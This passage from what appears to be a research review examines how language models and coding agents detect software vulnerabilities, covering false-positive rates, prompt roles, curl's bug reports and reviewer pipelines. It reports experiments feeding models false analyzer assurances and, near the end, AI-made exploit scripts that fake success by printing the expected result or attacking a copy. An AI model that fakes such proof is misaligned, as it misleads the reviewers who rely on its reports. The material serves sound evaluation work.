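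With a plain prompt, Claude Opus 4 kept 83% of the real alarms but also 74% of the false ones, for a d′ of about 0.3. The last method uses static analysis to collect the conditions that must hold for the program to get from the source to the sink. The model then judges whether those conditions can all hold together, looking up other functions as needed. With this method, Claude kept 88% of the real alarms and 6% of the false ones, which raised d′ to about 2.7. No role or change of wording in the earlier experiments helped nearly as much as giving the model these facts and a narrower question.

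Claude's filter would have left reviewers with about 112 alarms to read instead of 433, taking 17 seconds and costing 12 cents per alarm. It would also have discarded about 13 of the 105 real alarms. Whether that loss is acceptable depends on how much harm the missed bugs could do. Real use may be harder than the test, because Du and colleagues excluded alarms with incomplete code and cases that reviewers could not settle.

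Filtering an analyzer's alarms is easier for a model than searching code for flaws. An alarm identifies the line to examine, the kind of flaw to consider and often the path the data takes. The model can dismiss the alarm by finding one check that blocks that path. In an open search, the model must choose where to look, and every harmless line is another chance to raise a false alarm. A filter adds no alarms of its own, so it can't create new false positives or find flaws that the analyzer missed. If a filter kept 88% of CodeQL's real findings in the project comparison, recall on the known flaws would fall from 14% to about 12%.

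Some tools therefore use models before the analyzer as well as after it. IRIS asks a model to identify a project's sources and sinks, gives them to CodeQL, and has the model review the results. In tests by Li, Jiang and colleagues, IRIS with GPT-5.4 found 23 of 49 known path traversal flaws (which let an attacker reach files outside the permitted folder), while CodeQL alone found 16. But IRIS also raised more false alarms, 282 compared with 183. On the recent Java projects, 79% of its reports were false, about the same as CodeQL's 77%.

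*Trusting the Tool* (Liu and Gao, 2026) reports that in *Sifting the Noise* (2026), general coding agents also removed most of the false positives from security analyzers, again at the risk of discarding real vulnerabilities.

### How a model with an expert role treats an analyzer's notes

A model can filter an analyzer's warnings only if it checks the analyzer's claims instead of accepting them. Liu and Gao tested this with 11 model configurations on pairs of vulnerable and patched C and C++ functions from PrimeVul. Every audit used the system prompt "You are an expert C/C++ security auditor who reasons precisely about code," so the experiment measures how models in an expert role respond to evidence, not the effect of the role itself.

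The researchers built an analyzer that supplied notes on each function. A note could be an assurance, for example that an index is never negative at a certain line, or a concern that nothing guarantees this. The researchers then replaced some notes with false ones, which assured the model that the missing check was present in vulnerable functions or warned that the new check was missing from patched ones. The model could refute most of these by reading the function. For instance, one false assurance cited a line containing only `return -1;`.

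The table compares false notes with true notes about the same operations for two versions of one DeepSeek model.

| Model | Recall with true notes → false assurances | False positive rate with true notes → false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, no reasoning | 75% → 64% | 33% → 21% |
| DeepSeek, with reasoning | 87% → 90% | 63% → 45% |

False alarms made both versions flag fewer patched functions. When a note claimed that a check was missing, the model often looked for the check, found it and cleared the function. None of the 11 configurations flagged significantly more patched functions because of a false alarm. False assurances, however, significantly reduced recall in the version without reasoning and in four of seven models tested later, by 11 to 19 percentage points.

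In its audit answers, DeepSeek without reasoning disputed at least 80% of the false alarms but only 28% of the false assurances. When Liu and Gao asked it in a separate request to check each claim, it refuted 79% of the false alarms and 76% of the false assurances. So the model could usually recognise a false assurance, but it often didn't check during an audit. The prompt may have encouraged this by describing the analysis as exact for the function's own code, though it described alarms in the same way.

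By contrast, in the experiment by Shahriar and colleagues, telling Claude Sonnet 4.6 only that an earlier check had marked the code vulnerable made it flag more code, both vulnerable and non-vulnerable. Unlike a general verdict, an alarm about a particular line gives the model something specific to check. This may partly explain why filtering works, and it suggests that developers should give a model specific alarms instead of a general warning.

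However, models can reject too many alarms. In the separate check, DeepSeek also rejected 45% of the true concerns. Not every true concern is a vulnerability, since a calling function may supply the missing guarantee, but a filter that rejected true concerns at a similar rate would discard real findings.

Changing the wording did not reliably counter false assurances. Presenting assurances as claims to verify raised recall under false assurances from 64% to 82% in the first set of functions. In a second set, recall rose from 38% to 45%, which could be chance. Checking every note in a separate request, then telling the auditing model which ones the code contradicted, raised recall from 54% to 66% on 300 unseen pairs. For a second model, Qwen-Plus, the gain was half as large and not significant.

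### Which method raises fewer false positives

The answer depends on whether a developer considers the total number of false alarms or their number relative to real findings. The next table breaks down the known vulnerabilities in the project comparison by type. Each cell shows the number of known vulnerabilities found, followed by the total number of warnings.

| Type of flaw | Codex | Claude Code | CodeQL | Semgrep | SpotBugs (Java) or Clang (C) |
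|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory leak, C | 34 of 81 | 40 of 100 | 3 of 21 | 0 of 0 | 0 of 1 |
| Use of memory after release, C | 10 of 22 | 9 of 51 | 0 of 0 | 0 of 2 | 0 of 11 |
| Null pointer, C | 22 of 60 | 16 of 93 | 12 of 1,110 | 0 of 0 | 0 of 11 |
| Path traversal, Java | 37 of 63 | 44 of 118 | 16 of 199 | 6 of 2,075 | 16 of 910 |
| Command injection, Java | 2 of 5 | 5 of 12 | 0 of 1 | 1 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
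| Cross-site scripting, Java | 14 of 38 | 18 of 107 | 1 of 11 | 0 of 42 | 0 of 16 |
| Code injection, Java | 7 of 11 | 15 of 38 | 0 of 0 | 0 of 50 | 2 of 15 |
| Unreleased resource, Java | 39 of 75 | 45 of 107 | 5 of 10 | – | 3 of 4 |

For path traversal, both agents raised fewer false alarms than any of the analyzers and found more of the flaws. For null pointers, they also raised fewer false alarms than CodeQL and found more of the flaws. Semgrep raised no false alarms about null pointers and Clang's analyzer raised 11, both fewer than the agents, but neither analyzer found any of the flaws. Across both types, Codex raised 64 false alarms to CodeQL's 1,281 and found twice as many of the flaws.

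On the other six types, CodeQL raised fewer false alarms than Codex, but it found only 9 of the 181 vulnerabilities, while Codex found 106. An analyzer that reports so little takes little effort to keep running, but it is a poor substitute for an audit. For unreleased resources in Java, SpotBugs had the highest precision of any tool, though it gave only four warnings. The numbers for command injection are too small to rank the tools, and in the recent projects nearly every warning of that type was false, regardless of the tool.

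This ranking applies only to agents that can read a whole project and check suspected bugs. A model that sees one function and must answer immediately may flag almost everything. None of these studies compares analyzers with models while also testing the models with and without a security expert or attacker role. The Tencent filter may beat either method used alone, but its results cover three types of bug in one company's code, and nobody has run it and the coding agents on the same projects.

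## Security agents run on real codebases

An agent that audits a whole project starts with a folder of code and an instruction. It opens some of the files, searches for calls to suspicious functions, and stops when it judges it has seen enough. Then it writes reports, usually with a location, a severity rating and an explanation.

Auditing a real codebase leaves more room for error than labelling a snippet. The check that makes a line safe may be in a file the agent never opened. An agent may also describe one flaw in several reports, so reviewers have to decide which reports describe the same flaw before counting them. In unlabelled code, reviewers can measure only the false-report rate.

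Giving a model more freedom risks hallucinations and more false positives, according to GitHub's *How to scan for vulnerabilities*. GitHub's researchers credit strict instructions for part of their earlier success with CodeQL alerts, because these let them verify the model's work at each stage.

### Eleven web applications in 2025

Semgrep's *Finding vulnerabilities in modern web apps using Claude Code and OpenAI Codex* (2025) tested Claude Code (with Claude Sonnet 4) and Codex (with o4-mini) on 11 open-source Python web applications totaling more than 800,000 lines of code. Each agent searched every application once for each of six types of flaw. Semgrep sells a static analyzer, so it has an interest in the outcome, but it published its prompt, and its researchers checked all 445 findings by hand.

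The prompt was written as a request from a developer of the application and gave the agent no explicit role. The developer said "It's been reported to me that there are several" vulnerabilities of the given type, and "I need your expertise to find all of them!" The agent then had to explain why each one was real and fix it.

Semgrep used this wording for every type of flaw in every application, whether or not the flaw was present. In the framing experiment by Shahriar and colleagues, asking for violations raised false positives by 20 points, so Semgrep's prompt, which presents the flaws as fact, may well have inflated the number of reports. Semgrep did not test a neutral prompt for comparison.

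An insecure direct object reference (IDOR) lets a user reach someone else's data by changing an identifier in a request. Server-side request forgery lets an attacker make the server contact a machine of their choice.

| Type of flaw | Claude Code, real reports | False-report rate | Codex, real reports | False-report rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IDOR | 13 of 59 | 78% | 0 of 5 | 100% |
| Cross-site scripting | 12 of 74 | 84% | 0 of 28 | 100% |
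| Path traversal | 5 of 36 | 86% | 8 of 17 | 53% |
| Server-side request forgery | 8 of 65 | 88% | 8 of 23 | 65% |
| Authentication bypass | 6 of 58 | 90% | 5 of 37 | 86% |
| SQL injection | 2 of 38 | 95% | 0 of 5 | 100% |
| All types | 46 of 330 | 86% | 21 of 115 | 82% |

Both agents did badly on SQL injection and cross-site scripting, where they had to follow data through several files, which analyzers do mechanically. Some false reports, such as advice to rewrite a database query that was already safe, did little harm. But some suggested fixes broke working pages by escaping the same text twice.

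Accuracy also varied widely between applications, which the averages don't show. All ten of Claude Code's IDOR reports on one application were right, and all seven on another were wrong.

Semgrep repeated the IDOR search three times on three of the applications with the same prompt, and the findings differed every time. On one application, the runs gave 3, 6 and 11 findings, which only partly overlapped. Anyone who compares two prompts by running each once could easily mistake this variation for an effect of the wording.

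### Checks in files the agent did not connect

Semgrep's follow-up, *Can LLMs Detect IDORs?* (2025), sorted the IDOR reports by where the application checked permissions. In 22 of Claude Code's 59 reports, the application either had no check or had all the relevant code in one function or file, and more than half of those reports were right. The other 37 reports, where the permission logic was spread over several files or ran automatically in the web framework, were all wrong.

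Claude Code falsely reported that a function would return a project's details to anyone who supplied the project's number. The function had no permission check of its own, but it called another function that refused everyone except the owner. Semgrep found that the agents' reasoning rarely went beyond a single function or file, even though they had access to the whole codebase.

Other reports correctly described how a user could see someone else's data, but the data was public by design, as on a profile page. An agent can't always tell this from the code, because it depends on what the developers intended. A newer model did not help much either, with Codex running GPT-5-Codex right in only 2 of 44 reports.

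These errors differ from those in the whole-file test by Alexopoulos and colleagues, where models mostly misread code they had been given. When an agent can open any file, lack of access no longer explains a false report, but the agent still has to work out which file matters.

### Newer models are right more often but miss most flaws

Semgrep later built a benchmark from human-reviewed IDOR reports so it could measure recall as well. The benchmark has 275 labels from four codebases, and 144 of those labels mark real flaws. Its prompt explains what an IDOR is, what to look for, what not to look for and when to report something, which is far more guidance than the 2025 prompt gave.

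In Semgrep's *Kimi K3's Code Security Results Look Competitive* (2026), six of seven models had a precision of 84% to 91% with this prompt, and the seventh, Kimi K3, had 68%. Claude Code's precision in 2025 was 22%. The models, the prompt and the scoring have all changed, so nobody can say how much of the improvement came from the better prompt. All seven models were also very cautious, finding only 14% to 25% of the known flaws.

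Semgrep also ran six of the seven models in its own commercial system, which lists the addresses at which an application accepts requests and points the model at each one (*We have Mythos at Home*, 2026). GPT-5.6 Sol's recall rose from 25% to 73%, while its precision fell from 88% to 53%. For every 100 real flaws, it went from 25 correct reports and about 3 false ones to 73 correct reports and about 65 false ones. By this count, directing the model to more places added more than one false report for each extra real flaw it found.

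The exact percentages are unreliable. In August, Semgrep's *We benchmarked A LOT of models, here's how they compare to Mythos* (2026) compared 17 configurations and found precision from 68% to 89% and recall from 7% to 38%. Claude Opus 4.8 had the lowest precision, 68%, down from 91% in July. Semgrep warns that the rule for matching a report to a label can change the results a lot, so a ten-point gap between two models on this benchmark is weak evidence of a real difference.

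### A minimal prompt against an attacker prompt

None of Semgrep's tests varied the role. In October 2026, *How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?* came closer, by running agents on the same code with a minimal prompt and with a much longer one that casts the model as an attacker. The researchers used DeepSec, an open-source scanner from Vercel Labs, which works in three steps:

1. Simple pattern matching picks out the files most likely to contain a flaw.
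2. An agent investigates these files in batches and writes reports.
3. The same model rereads each of its reports in a new session and drops those it no longer believes.

The researchers then merged duplicates and had a model from a different family review the remaining reports. They counted a new finding as confirmed only after a working demonstration. Their false-report rate is the share of reports that survived the self-check but failed one of these later tests or remained unresolved.

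The agents examined about 150 files of a program that passes requests on to AI models. The researchers withheld the program's name because some of the flaws were still unpatched. Nobody had published these flaws, so the models could not have memorized them, which is an advantage over tests built from old CVE records.

The minimal prompt is a few sentences of instructions to review the code for vulnerabilities without running anything, and to skip generated files. The engineered prompt keeps these restrictions and adds much more text, some of which should encourage reports and some discourage them.

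- Encouraging reports: the model is "a world-class security researcher" who thinks like an attacker and finds what automated tools miss. It should look for any security issue at all, with the help of about 27 categories of flaw and a list of ways around login checks. It should also not accept certain outer layers of protection as sufficient.
- Discouraging reports: many of the selected files will turn out to be false alarms. The model should check whether the code already cleans the input or blocks the attack, and should not report a flaw that existing protections fully prevent.

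The table gives confirmed vulnerabilities per run, then the false-report rate, averaged over two runs. The last column covers six versions of the engineered prompt with extra facts about the codebase, such as which functions call which.

| Model | Minimal prompt | Engineered prompt | Engineered prompt with extra facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 80.0 / 10.0% | 86.5 / 6.5% | 77.5–91.0 / 5.3–9.4% |
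| Composer-2.5 | 72.5 / 18.4% | 91.5 / 11.2% | 67.0–87.0 / 13.5–18.8% |
| GLM-5.1 | 30.5 / 13.3% | 71.5 / 28.4% | 31.5–42.0 / 13.7–29.4% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 13.0 / 32.3% | 21.0 / 20.8% | 17.0–25.5 / 15.8–32.9% |

All four models found more real vulnerabilities with the engineered prompt alone, and three of them also had a lower false-report rate. Composer-2.5's rates work out to about 16 false reports per run with the minimal prompt and about 12 with the engineered one, while its confirmed findings rose by 19. A greater willingness to flag code would have raised both numbers, so it can't explain this result. In the role experiments on snippets, by contrast, adding a role never improved discrimination between vulnerable and safe code.

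With the longer prompt, GLM-5.1 produced 41 more confirmed findings per run but also about 24 more false reports. A team with time to review them might still prefer that prompt, since most of the extra reports were real.

### How much of the gain belongs to the attacker role

The researchers added the attacker role together with the other prompt changes, so the role's own effect is unknown. The instructions about existing protections seem at least as likely as the role to have lowered the false-report rate, since they require the checks that agents missed in Semgrep's test. The study did not test the engineered prompt without the attacker wording, which would be needed to isolate the role's effect.

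Every condition also included the attacker role. Reports from the minimal prompt went through the same self-check as the others, and the self-check prompt casts the model as a world-class security researcher who should think like an attacker. In the self-check, the role works differently, because the model has to construct a concrete attack and treat failure to do so as a sign that the report is false.

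The gain in confirmed findings is also less certain than it looks. In the six versions that added extra facts to the engineered prompt, GLM-5.1 found only 31.5 to 42 vulnerabilities, close to the 30.5 it found with the minimal prompt. Those runs cost $13 to $24 each, also nearer to the $13 for the minimal prompt than to the $71 for the engineered prompt alone. The extra facts may have distracted the model or cut its search short. But the runs with the engineered prompt alone came from a separate part of the study, so they may have differed in more than the prompt.

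The false-report rates were more consistent. GPT-5.5's rate was lower than its minimal-prompt rate in all seven engineered-prompt conditions, and GLM-5.1's was higher in all seven. Composer-2.5 and Gemma had lower rates in six of the seven, though two of Composer's differences were only a tenth of a point. Each model's comparisons use the same two minimal-prompt runs, so one unusual run would shift all seven comparisons in the same direction.

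Each condition had only two runs. GPT-5.5 found 88 and 72 vulnerabilities with the minimal prompt and 91 and 82 with the engineered one, so chance could account for its gain. For the other three models, both runs with the engineered prompt found more than either run with the minimal one.

### The same attacker prompt in 24 configurations

The other part of the study ran the engineered prompt on 24 combinations of a model and an agent program. The false-report rate ranged from 5.5% for one version of DeepSeek V4 Pro to 34.5% for MiniMax-M3. An agent given an attacker role can therefore have a low false-report rate. The range can't be attributed to the models alone, because the GPT models ran in Codex, the Claude models in Claude Code's framework, and most of the open models in a simpler agent.

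Two versions of DeepSeek V4 Pro were run with the same agent program. The later version (0813) had a false-report rate of 5.5%, down from 26.3% for the earlier one (0423), but it also confirmed fewer vulnerabilities per run, 50 compared with 69.

A strict self-check may be part of the reason. The researchers reviewed the reports that 12 of the models had dropped from their own results. Of the 1,232 that the models had explicitly rejected, 680 were true, 541 were false, and 11 were unresolved.

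It still did better than discarding reports at random. About 44% of the rejected reports were false, compared with 30% or less of the vulnerability reports each model kept. Many of the rejected true reports repeated a finding the model had kept elsewhere. After merging duplicates, the researchers counted 3,979 real findings kept and 455 (about one in ten) lost. These totals and the last column below include ordinary bugs as well as vulnerabilities.

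| Model | Confirmed vulnerabilities per run | False-report rate | Real findings that survived the self-check |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro (0813) | 50.0 | 5.5% | 77% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 95.0 | 5.9% | 98% |
| Grok 4.6 | 80.0 | 8.6% | 97% |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 96.0 | 8.8% | 82% |
| GLM-5.3 | 121.0 | 15.0% | 87% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 76.5 | 15.8% | 93% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 58.0 | 30.1% | 79% |

DeepSeek V4 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol had almost the same false-report rate, but they reached it differently. GPT-5.6 Sol dropped only nine reports in two runs. DeepSeek V4 Pro dropped 100, of which 66 were real. Someone choosing an agent by its false-report rate would see no difference between them, although GPT-5.6 Sol delivered nearly twice as many vulnerabilities. (The self-check has a model judge its own reports, which is a different method from giving them to a separate reviewer with orders to refute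 them.)

The researchers confirmed 265 distinct vulnerabilities across all 24 configurations, and the best configuration found 160 of them in two runs. The models tended to overrate severity, partly because they couldn't see protections outside the code, such as network rules. A maintainer who knows about those protections might reject some findings that the study counts as confirmed.

### Reports to the curl project

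The maintainers of curl have published such verdicts for years. curl is a program and library for transferring data over the internet, with billions of installations, and until early 2026 it paid rewards for vulnerability reports. Its lead developer, Stenberg, gives a useful baseline in *The I in LLM stands for intelligence*. At that early count, the maintainers had confirmed 64 of 415 reports (15%), so most reports from people did not describe a vulnerability either.

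The rate then fell, and Stenberg (2025) reports in *Death by a thousand slops* that only about 5% of the reports received by early July 2025 had proved genuine. About 20% were "AI slop", meaning worthless text from a model. In its account of a talk, the Linux news site LWN describes several remedies that Stenberg tried. Reporters had to declare whether they had used AI, but after three or four reports people stopped admitting it. Banned reporters could open new accounts the next day. Public shaming helped a little. The project finally ended its rewards on February 1, 2026.

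The reports changed within weeks. Stenberg (2026) writes in *High-Quality Chaos* that by April slop was no longer a problem and the share of reports confirmed as vulnerabilities had returned to 15% to 16%, even though almost every report now involved AI. More of the rejected reports described a real bug. But reports were arriving about twice as fast as in 2025, and the maintainers became so overloaded that they took no vulnerability reports in July (Stenberg, 2026).

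In May 2026, someone with access to Anthropic's Claude Mythos, a model with strong hacking abilities, ran it on curl's code and sent the project a report listing five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. According to *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (Stenberg, 2026), the maintainers accepted one after several hours of work. Three of the others described behavior that curl's documentation already covers, and one was a bug but not a vulnerability. The method notes describe a second look at the source code for every candidate, so rereading the code had not prevented these errors.

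The second scan came from OSS Scanner, a service that Anthropic offers to open-source projects. On November 5 it sent curl 45 claimed vulnerabilities. Stenberg gives his verdicts on them in *curl on OSS-Scanner*.

| Maintainers' verdict | Reports |
|---|---|
| Vulnerability | 5 |
| Bug, but not a vulnerability | 36 |
| Not a bug | 3 |
| Completely wrong | 1 |

The false-report rate is 89% if only vulnerabilities count as real findings, and 9% if any real defect counts. Both figures are correct, but they would lead a reader to opposite opinions of the tool. The one completely wrong report described the problem backwards, and its suggested fix would have introduced the vulnerability it warned about.

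Stenberg concludes that the reports are good but far too readily classify bugs as vulnerabilities. Many recent reports to curl depend on strange sequences of options that no real application is likely to use. Giving a model an attacker role might encourage it to search for such sequences, but no one has tested that on curl. The maintainers had also recently decided to be stricter about the lowest severity level, so they might have accepted some of the 36 bugs as vulnerabilities a year earlier.

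curl is an especially hard place to score well. Other AI tools had led to between two and three hundred bug fixes in the months before the Mythos scan, on top of years of conventional testing. When few vulnerabilities are left, even an agent that rarely errs will have a high false-report rate.

### Other projects and companies

curl's experience fits a wider opinion. In ISRG's *Vulnerabilities and Best Practices in an LLM World* (2026), Josh Aas of the Internet Security Research Group, which runs the Let's Encrypt certificate service, writes that a model's report to an open-source project in 2025 was probably slop. By July 2026, Aas thought, such a report probably pointed to a real bug, though models still often misjudged how severe or exploitable it was. Aas gives no figures, so this is an informed judgment, but the OSS Scanner results match it closely.

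Where companies do give figures, they vary widely:

- Anthropic ran Claude Mythos Preview on 281 open-source projects and collected 23,019 possible vulnerabilities. Outside security firms reviewed 1,900 and judged 90.8% of them real, according to Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked*. Nobody outside Anthropic had reviewed the other 21,119, and the 90.8% applies to them only if the reviewed cases were typical.
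- Palo Alto Networks, a security company, saw about 30% false positives across its own products with Mythos and two other models, as reported in Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026). The rate fell as the company adapted the model to the environment it was searching.

In November 2026, Echo, a software component security company, compared Claude Mythos 5.1, GPT-5.6 Sol and GLM-5.3 by running each with the same search framework on two Java libraries and one JavaScript package. Mitchell (2026) reports in *AI vulnerability models find almost no common flaws* that the models produced 446 findings, which Echo reduced to 121.

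The 325 findings Echo removed included repeated reports as well as unreachable flaws, documented behavior and false positives. The article doesn't give a count for each, so the 73% of findings removed is not a false-report rate. If half of the removed findings were repeats, the false-report rate among distinct findings would be about 57%, but the true share of repeats could be much higher or lower.

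The models mostly reported different issues. Of the 121 issues, only one appeared in all three models' results, and 100 appeared in just one. Keeping only the issues that at least two models reported would have discarded most of the list. The severity ratings were also unreliable. The models rated 45% of the issues High or Critical, but only 26% kept such a rating after testing. GLM-5.3 rated one issue Critical and Mythos rated it High, while GPT-5.6 Sol considered it documented behavior. Echo rated it Low after testing.

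### Prompts are missing from the field evidence

These accounts are the best guide to how much work false reports cause, but they can't show how giving a model an expert or attacker role affects false positives. People who report flaws to curl rarely name the model they used, let alone the prompt. Stenberg did not know which model Anthropic runs for OSS Scanner either.

The change over time doesn't show the effect of prompts either. Between mid-2025 and late 2026, the models improved, curl stopped paying for reports, and its maintainers raised their standard for what counts as a vulnerability. Any of these could have changed the share of reports that the maintainers accept. Reporters may also have changed their prompts, but there is no record of it.

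Maintainers also see only the reports that someone decided to send. Suppose an attacker prompt produces 50 false alarms and one real vulnerability, and a researcher deletes the false alarms before writing to the project. The maintainers receive one correct report, just as they would if a neutral prompt had produced only that one.

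## Adding a second reviewer or a proof of exploitability

To get the extra findings of an attacker-minded search with fewer false alarms, a developer can let the first model flag freely and then use a second stage to remove the findings that don't hold up. This stage may be another model, the same model with new instructions, or a program that runs an attack and checks whether it worked.

### When a second stage helps

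In the earlier invented program of 10,000 functions, the model with a role flagged 80 vulnerable functions and 6,930 safe ones. Suppose a reviewer rejects half of these findings but cannot tell real ones from false ones. That leaves 40 real findings and 3,465 false ones. There is half as much to read, but half of the real findings are lost and precision is still 1.14%. A reviewer who rejects 90% of the false findings and 10% of the real ones would leave 693 false and 72 real, raising precision to 9.4%.

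The general rule is:

real ÷ false afterwards = real ÷ false before × (share of real findings kept ÷ share of false findings kept)

The last factor is 1 for the first reviewer and 9 for the second. Precision improves whenever this factor is above 1. Recall can't rise, and *Case-Level Verification in Scanner-LLM Cascades* (2026) notes the same about models that filter a scanner's alarms.

Adding another reviewer of the better kind helps much less if the two tend to make the same mistakes. If their mistakes were independent, only 1% of the false findings would get past both, leaving 65 real findings and 69 false ones, for a precision of 48%. If the second reviewer also accepted half of the false findings that the first accepted, 347 false findings would remain and precision would be only 16%. Two copies of one model are likely to share mistakes because they learned from the same text.

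### An auditor and a critic

*Large Language Model-Powered Smart Contract Vulnerability Detection* (Hu, Huang and colleagues, 2023) describes GPTLens, an early two-stage design for auditing smart contracts, which are programs that run on a blockchain. GPT-4 first acted as an auditor and listed up to three severe flaws that would benefit an attacker, with its settings adjusted to make its answers vary. It then acted as a "meticulous and harsh critic" and scored each finding for correctness, severity and profit to an attacker. The program kept the finding with the highest score.

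The study tested 13 contracts three times each. Every contract had one known vulnerability, and an answer counted only if it gave the right function, flaw and reasoning.

| Method | Correct, out of 39 |
|---|---|
| One auditor gives one finding | 13 |
| One auditor gives three, random choice | 7 |
| One auditor gives three, critic chooses | 18 |
| One auditor gives three, perfect choice | 25 |
| Two auditors give three each, critic chooses | 23 |
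| Two auditors give three each, perfect choice | 29 |

Asking for more findings made the correct one more likely to appear but harder to pick out, and the critic did so far better than chance. In one case, the auditor flagged a `Transfer` statement as a call to an outside contract, and the critic correctly identified it as only writing a log entry. Every contract tested was vulnerable, so the test could not show whether the critic would reject every finding on safe code.

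Widyasari, Ang and colleagues (2025), in *Let the Trial Begin*, adapted GPTLens to C and C++ and ran it on the 435 patched pairs of PrimeVul. This time they used the critic's score to classify each function as vulnerable or not, with a threshold of 5 out of 9. GPT-3.5 flagged both versions in 89% of pairs and GPT-4o in 55%. The median scores were 7.25 and 6.75 respectively, so the critic rejected little despite being told to be harsh.

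### A mock trial

Widyasari and colleagues proposed VulTrial, which gives one model four roles based on a courtroom. A security researcher lists all potential vulnerabilities. The code's author either disputes each claim or accepts it and suggests a fix. A moderator summarizes both sides, and a review board rules on every claim. VulTrial flags a function only if the board finds a valid, highly severe flaw that needs fixing immediately.

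The table compares it with GPTLens and with one model that reasons step by step. Recall and the false positive rate are calculated from the published results for pairs.

| Model and method | Recall | False positive rate | Pairs right | Pairs reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, alone | 11% | 10% | 6.2% | 5.5% |
| GPT-3.5, GPTLens | 94% | 95% | 4.6% | 5.5% |
| GPT-3.5, VulTrial | 25% | 23% | 15.6% | 14.3% |
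| GPT-4o, alone | 19% | 17% | 9.2% | 6.7% |
| GPT-4o, GPTLens | 66% | 62% | 10.1% | 6.4% |
| GPT-4o, VulTrial | 60% | 53% | 18.6% | 11.5% |

Widyasari and colleagues stress that VulTrial got about twice as many pairs right as GPT-4o alone. But it also tripled the false positive rate. With GPT-3.5, VulTrial reversed nearly as many pairs as it got right, so its gain with that model came almost entirely from flagging more code.

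Removing one reviewer while keeping the researcher is a fairer test of the reviewers. In a version with a fine-tuned moderator, GPT-4o flagged 78% of vulnerable functions and 74% of patched ones when nobody defended the code. When the code's author was included to defend it, the rates fell to 57% and 47%. The defence removed about 36% of the false flags and 26% of the correct ones, which gives a factor of only about 1.15 in the rule above.

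Further debate made the results worse. Over three rounds, the false positive rate rose from 47% to 56% and recall rose from 57% to 63%, because the agent playing the code's author conceded more and more claims. Removing the moderator seemed to make VulTrial flag very little code, but the paper reports the same four figures for another experiment, so one set may be an error.

These models are old, but Liu and Böhme (2026) have since tested VulTrial with a newer one, Claude Sonnet 4.6, on 50 vulnerable functions from recent CVEs. In the same paper, *LLM-based Code Auditing by Inferring and Evaluating Developer Assumptions*, they also added VulTrial's reviewers after their own method, Creed, which asks a model what the developer assumed and when that assumption would fail.

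| Method | Known flaws explained, out of 50 | All findings | Findings per known flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| One prompt with an expert role | 27 | 141 | 5.2 |
| VulTrial | 21 | 69 | 3.3 |
| Creed | 39 | 310 | 7.9 |
| Creed with VulTrial's reviewers | 18 | about 50 | 2.8 |

When the reviewers checked Creed's findings, they kept about 12% of those that did not match the known flaw and 46% of those that did. They were therefore nearly 4 times as likely to keep a matching finding, a much better result than in the GPT-4o test, but they discarded more than half of the known flaws. Some of the unmatched findings were also real. Liu and Böhme checked the first finding Creed gave for each function, and 14 of the 50 described a genuine flaw other than the known one.

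The best controlled evidence on adding a reviewer comes from *The Model Proposes, the Code Disposes* (Moutesidis, 2026), whose design was fixed before the first run. Claude Sonnet 5 attacked a deliberately vulnerable web shop 20 times, and in half of the runs a model checked each finding against the recorded evidence. Median precision was 47% with the check and 35% without it, so more than half of the reported findings were false even with the check. Recall didn't differ significantly. In a follow-up with 40 runs, fixed rules alone removed no false positives, so the improvement in precision came from the model's judgement. The full design kept 93.8% of the true findings. All these figures depend on another model's verdicts about which findings were true, and people haven't yet checked those verdicts.

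### Reviewers ordered to refute

Agarwal (2026), in *Refute-or-Promote*, tried to make reviewers' mistakes less alike. In this method, several agents first search different parts of a project for possible flaws. Each candidate then goes through four stages:

1. One agent argues that the flaw is real. Two others have orders to refute it and see only the claim, so the first agent's reasoning can't sway them.
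2. Two agents argue for the flaw and three against. Of the three, one gets the full analysis, one gets only the claim, and one from a stronger model gets a partial summary.
3. An agent tests the flaw by running code, and others try to lower its severity rating.
4. A model from a different family reviews a short summary with a fresh eye.

Over 31 days and seven targets, the reviewers rejected about 135 of roughly 171 candidates (79%). In the two campaigns that used the settled procedure, they rejected 25 of 30 (83%). The method led to four CVEs. A human chose the targets and overruled some decisions.

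A high rejection rate doesn't prove that the reviewers are accurate, because nobody checked how many of the rejected candidates were real. In DeepSec's self-check, more than half of the reports that models explicitly rejected were true. Agarwal documents a case in which the reviewers unanimously rejected an overflow in the image library lcms2 because they believed an attacker would need a file of at least 174 MB. Another agent, told to look for ways to make the flaw more useful, found a 4.8 KB trigger, and the flaw became CVE-2026-41254.

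The agents were also unanimously wrong in the other direction. In an earlier campaign, before testing was compulsory, more than 80 agents endorsed a supposed flaw in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library. Ten of them were assigned specifically to review it. The supposed flaw was a padding oracle, which lets an attacker decrypt a message by sending many altered copies and watching how the program reacts to each.

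All the agents wrongly assumed that an altered message with valid padding would give the program the real key. It gives a wrong key, which fails a later check, so the attacker sees the same result as for invalid padding. A new agent compiled OpenSSL and ran three test cases, which showed that the two kinds of failure returned identical values and that the flaw did not exist.

These ten reviewers shared an assumption, so their agreement was little stronger evidence than one reviewer's opinion. If they had been independent, each with an even chance of accepting a false claim, all ten would have accepted it about once in a thousand times. A reviewer from a different model family may help. In Agarwal's campaigns, the outside critic caught about five false findings that had passed the other reviewers. But Agarwal also cites Kim and colleagues (2025), who found that when two models are both wrong,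 they give the same wrong answer about 60% of the time.

Agarwal worked alone and didn't test the method with any part removed. The results therefore don't show whether the instruction to refute, the different information or the second model family reduced false positives most, or whether a neutral reviewer would have done as well.

### Proof by execution

Running an attack settles some questions that reviewers can only argue about. To test the invented `set_name`, a tester could log in as an ordinary user, submit a 36-byte name, and try to open a page reserved for administrators. If the page opens, the attack works. The tester then installs the version with the length check and repeats the attack, which should now fail.

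The second run, on patched software, matters because a script can appear to prove a flaw it never triggers. *From Runnable to Verifiable* (2026) reran 30 AI-made demonstrations of known vulnerabilities on patched software, and 20 still reported success. One was meant to crash OpenSSL with a malformed message, but it passed a null pointer directly to a function inside the library, which crashes any version.

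*PoC-Gym* (2026) describes scripts that just print the expected result, and others that create a small copy of the flaw and attack the copy. Instructing a model to produce an exploit can encourage such shortcuts.

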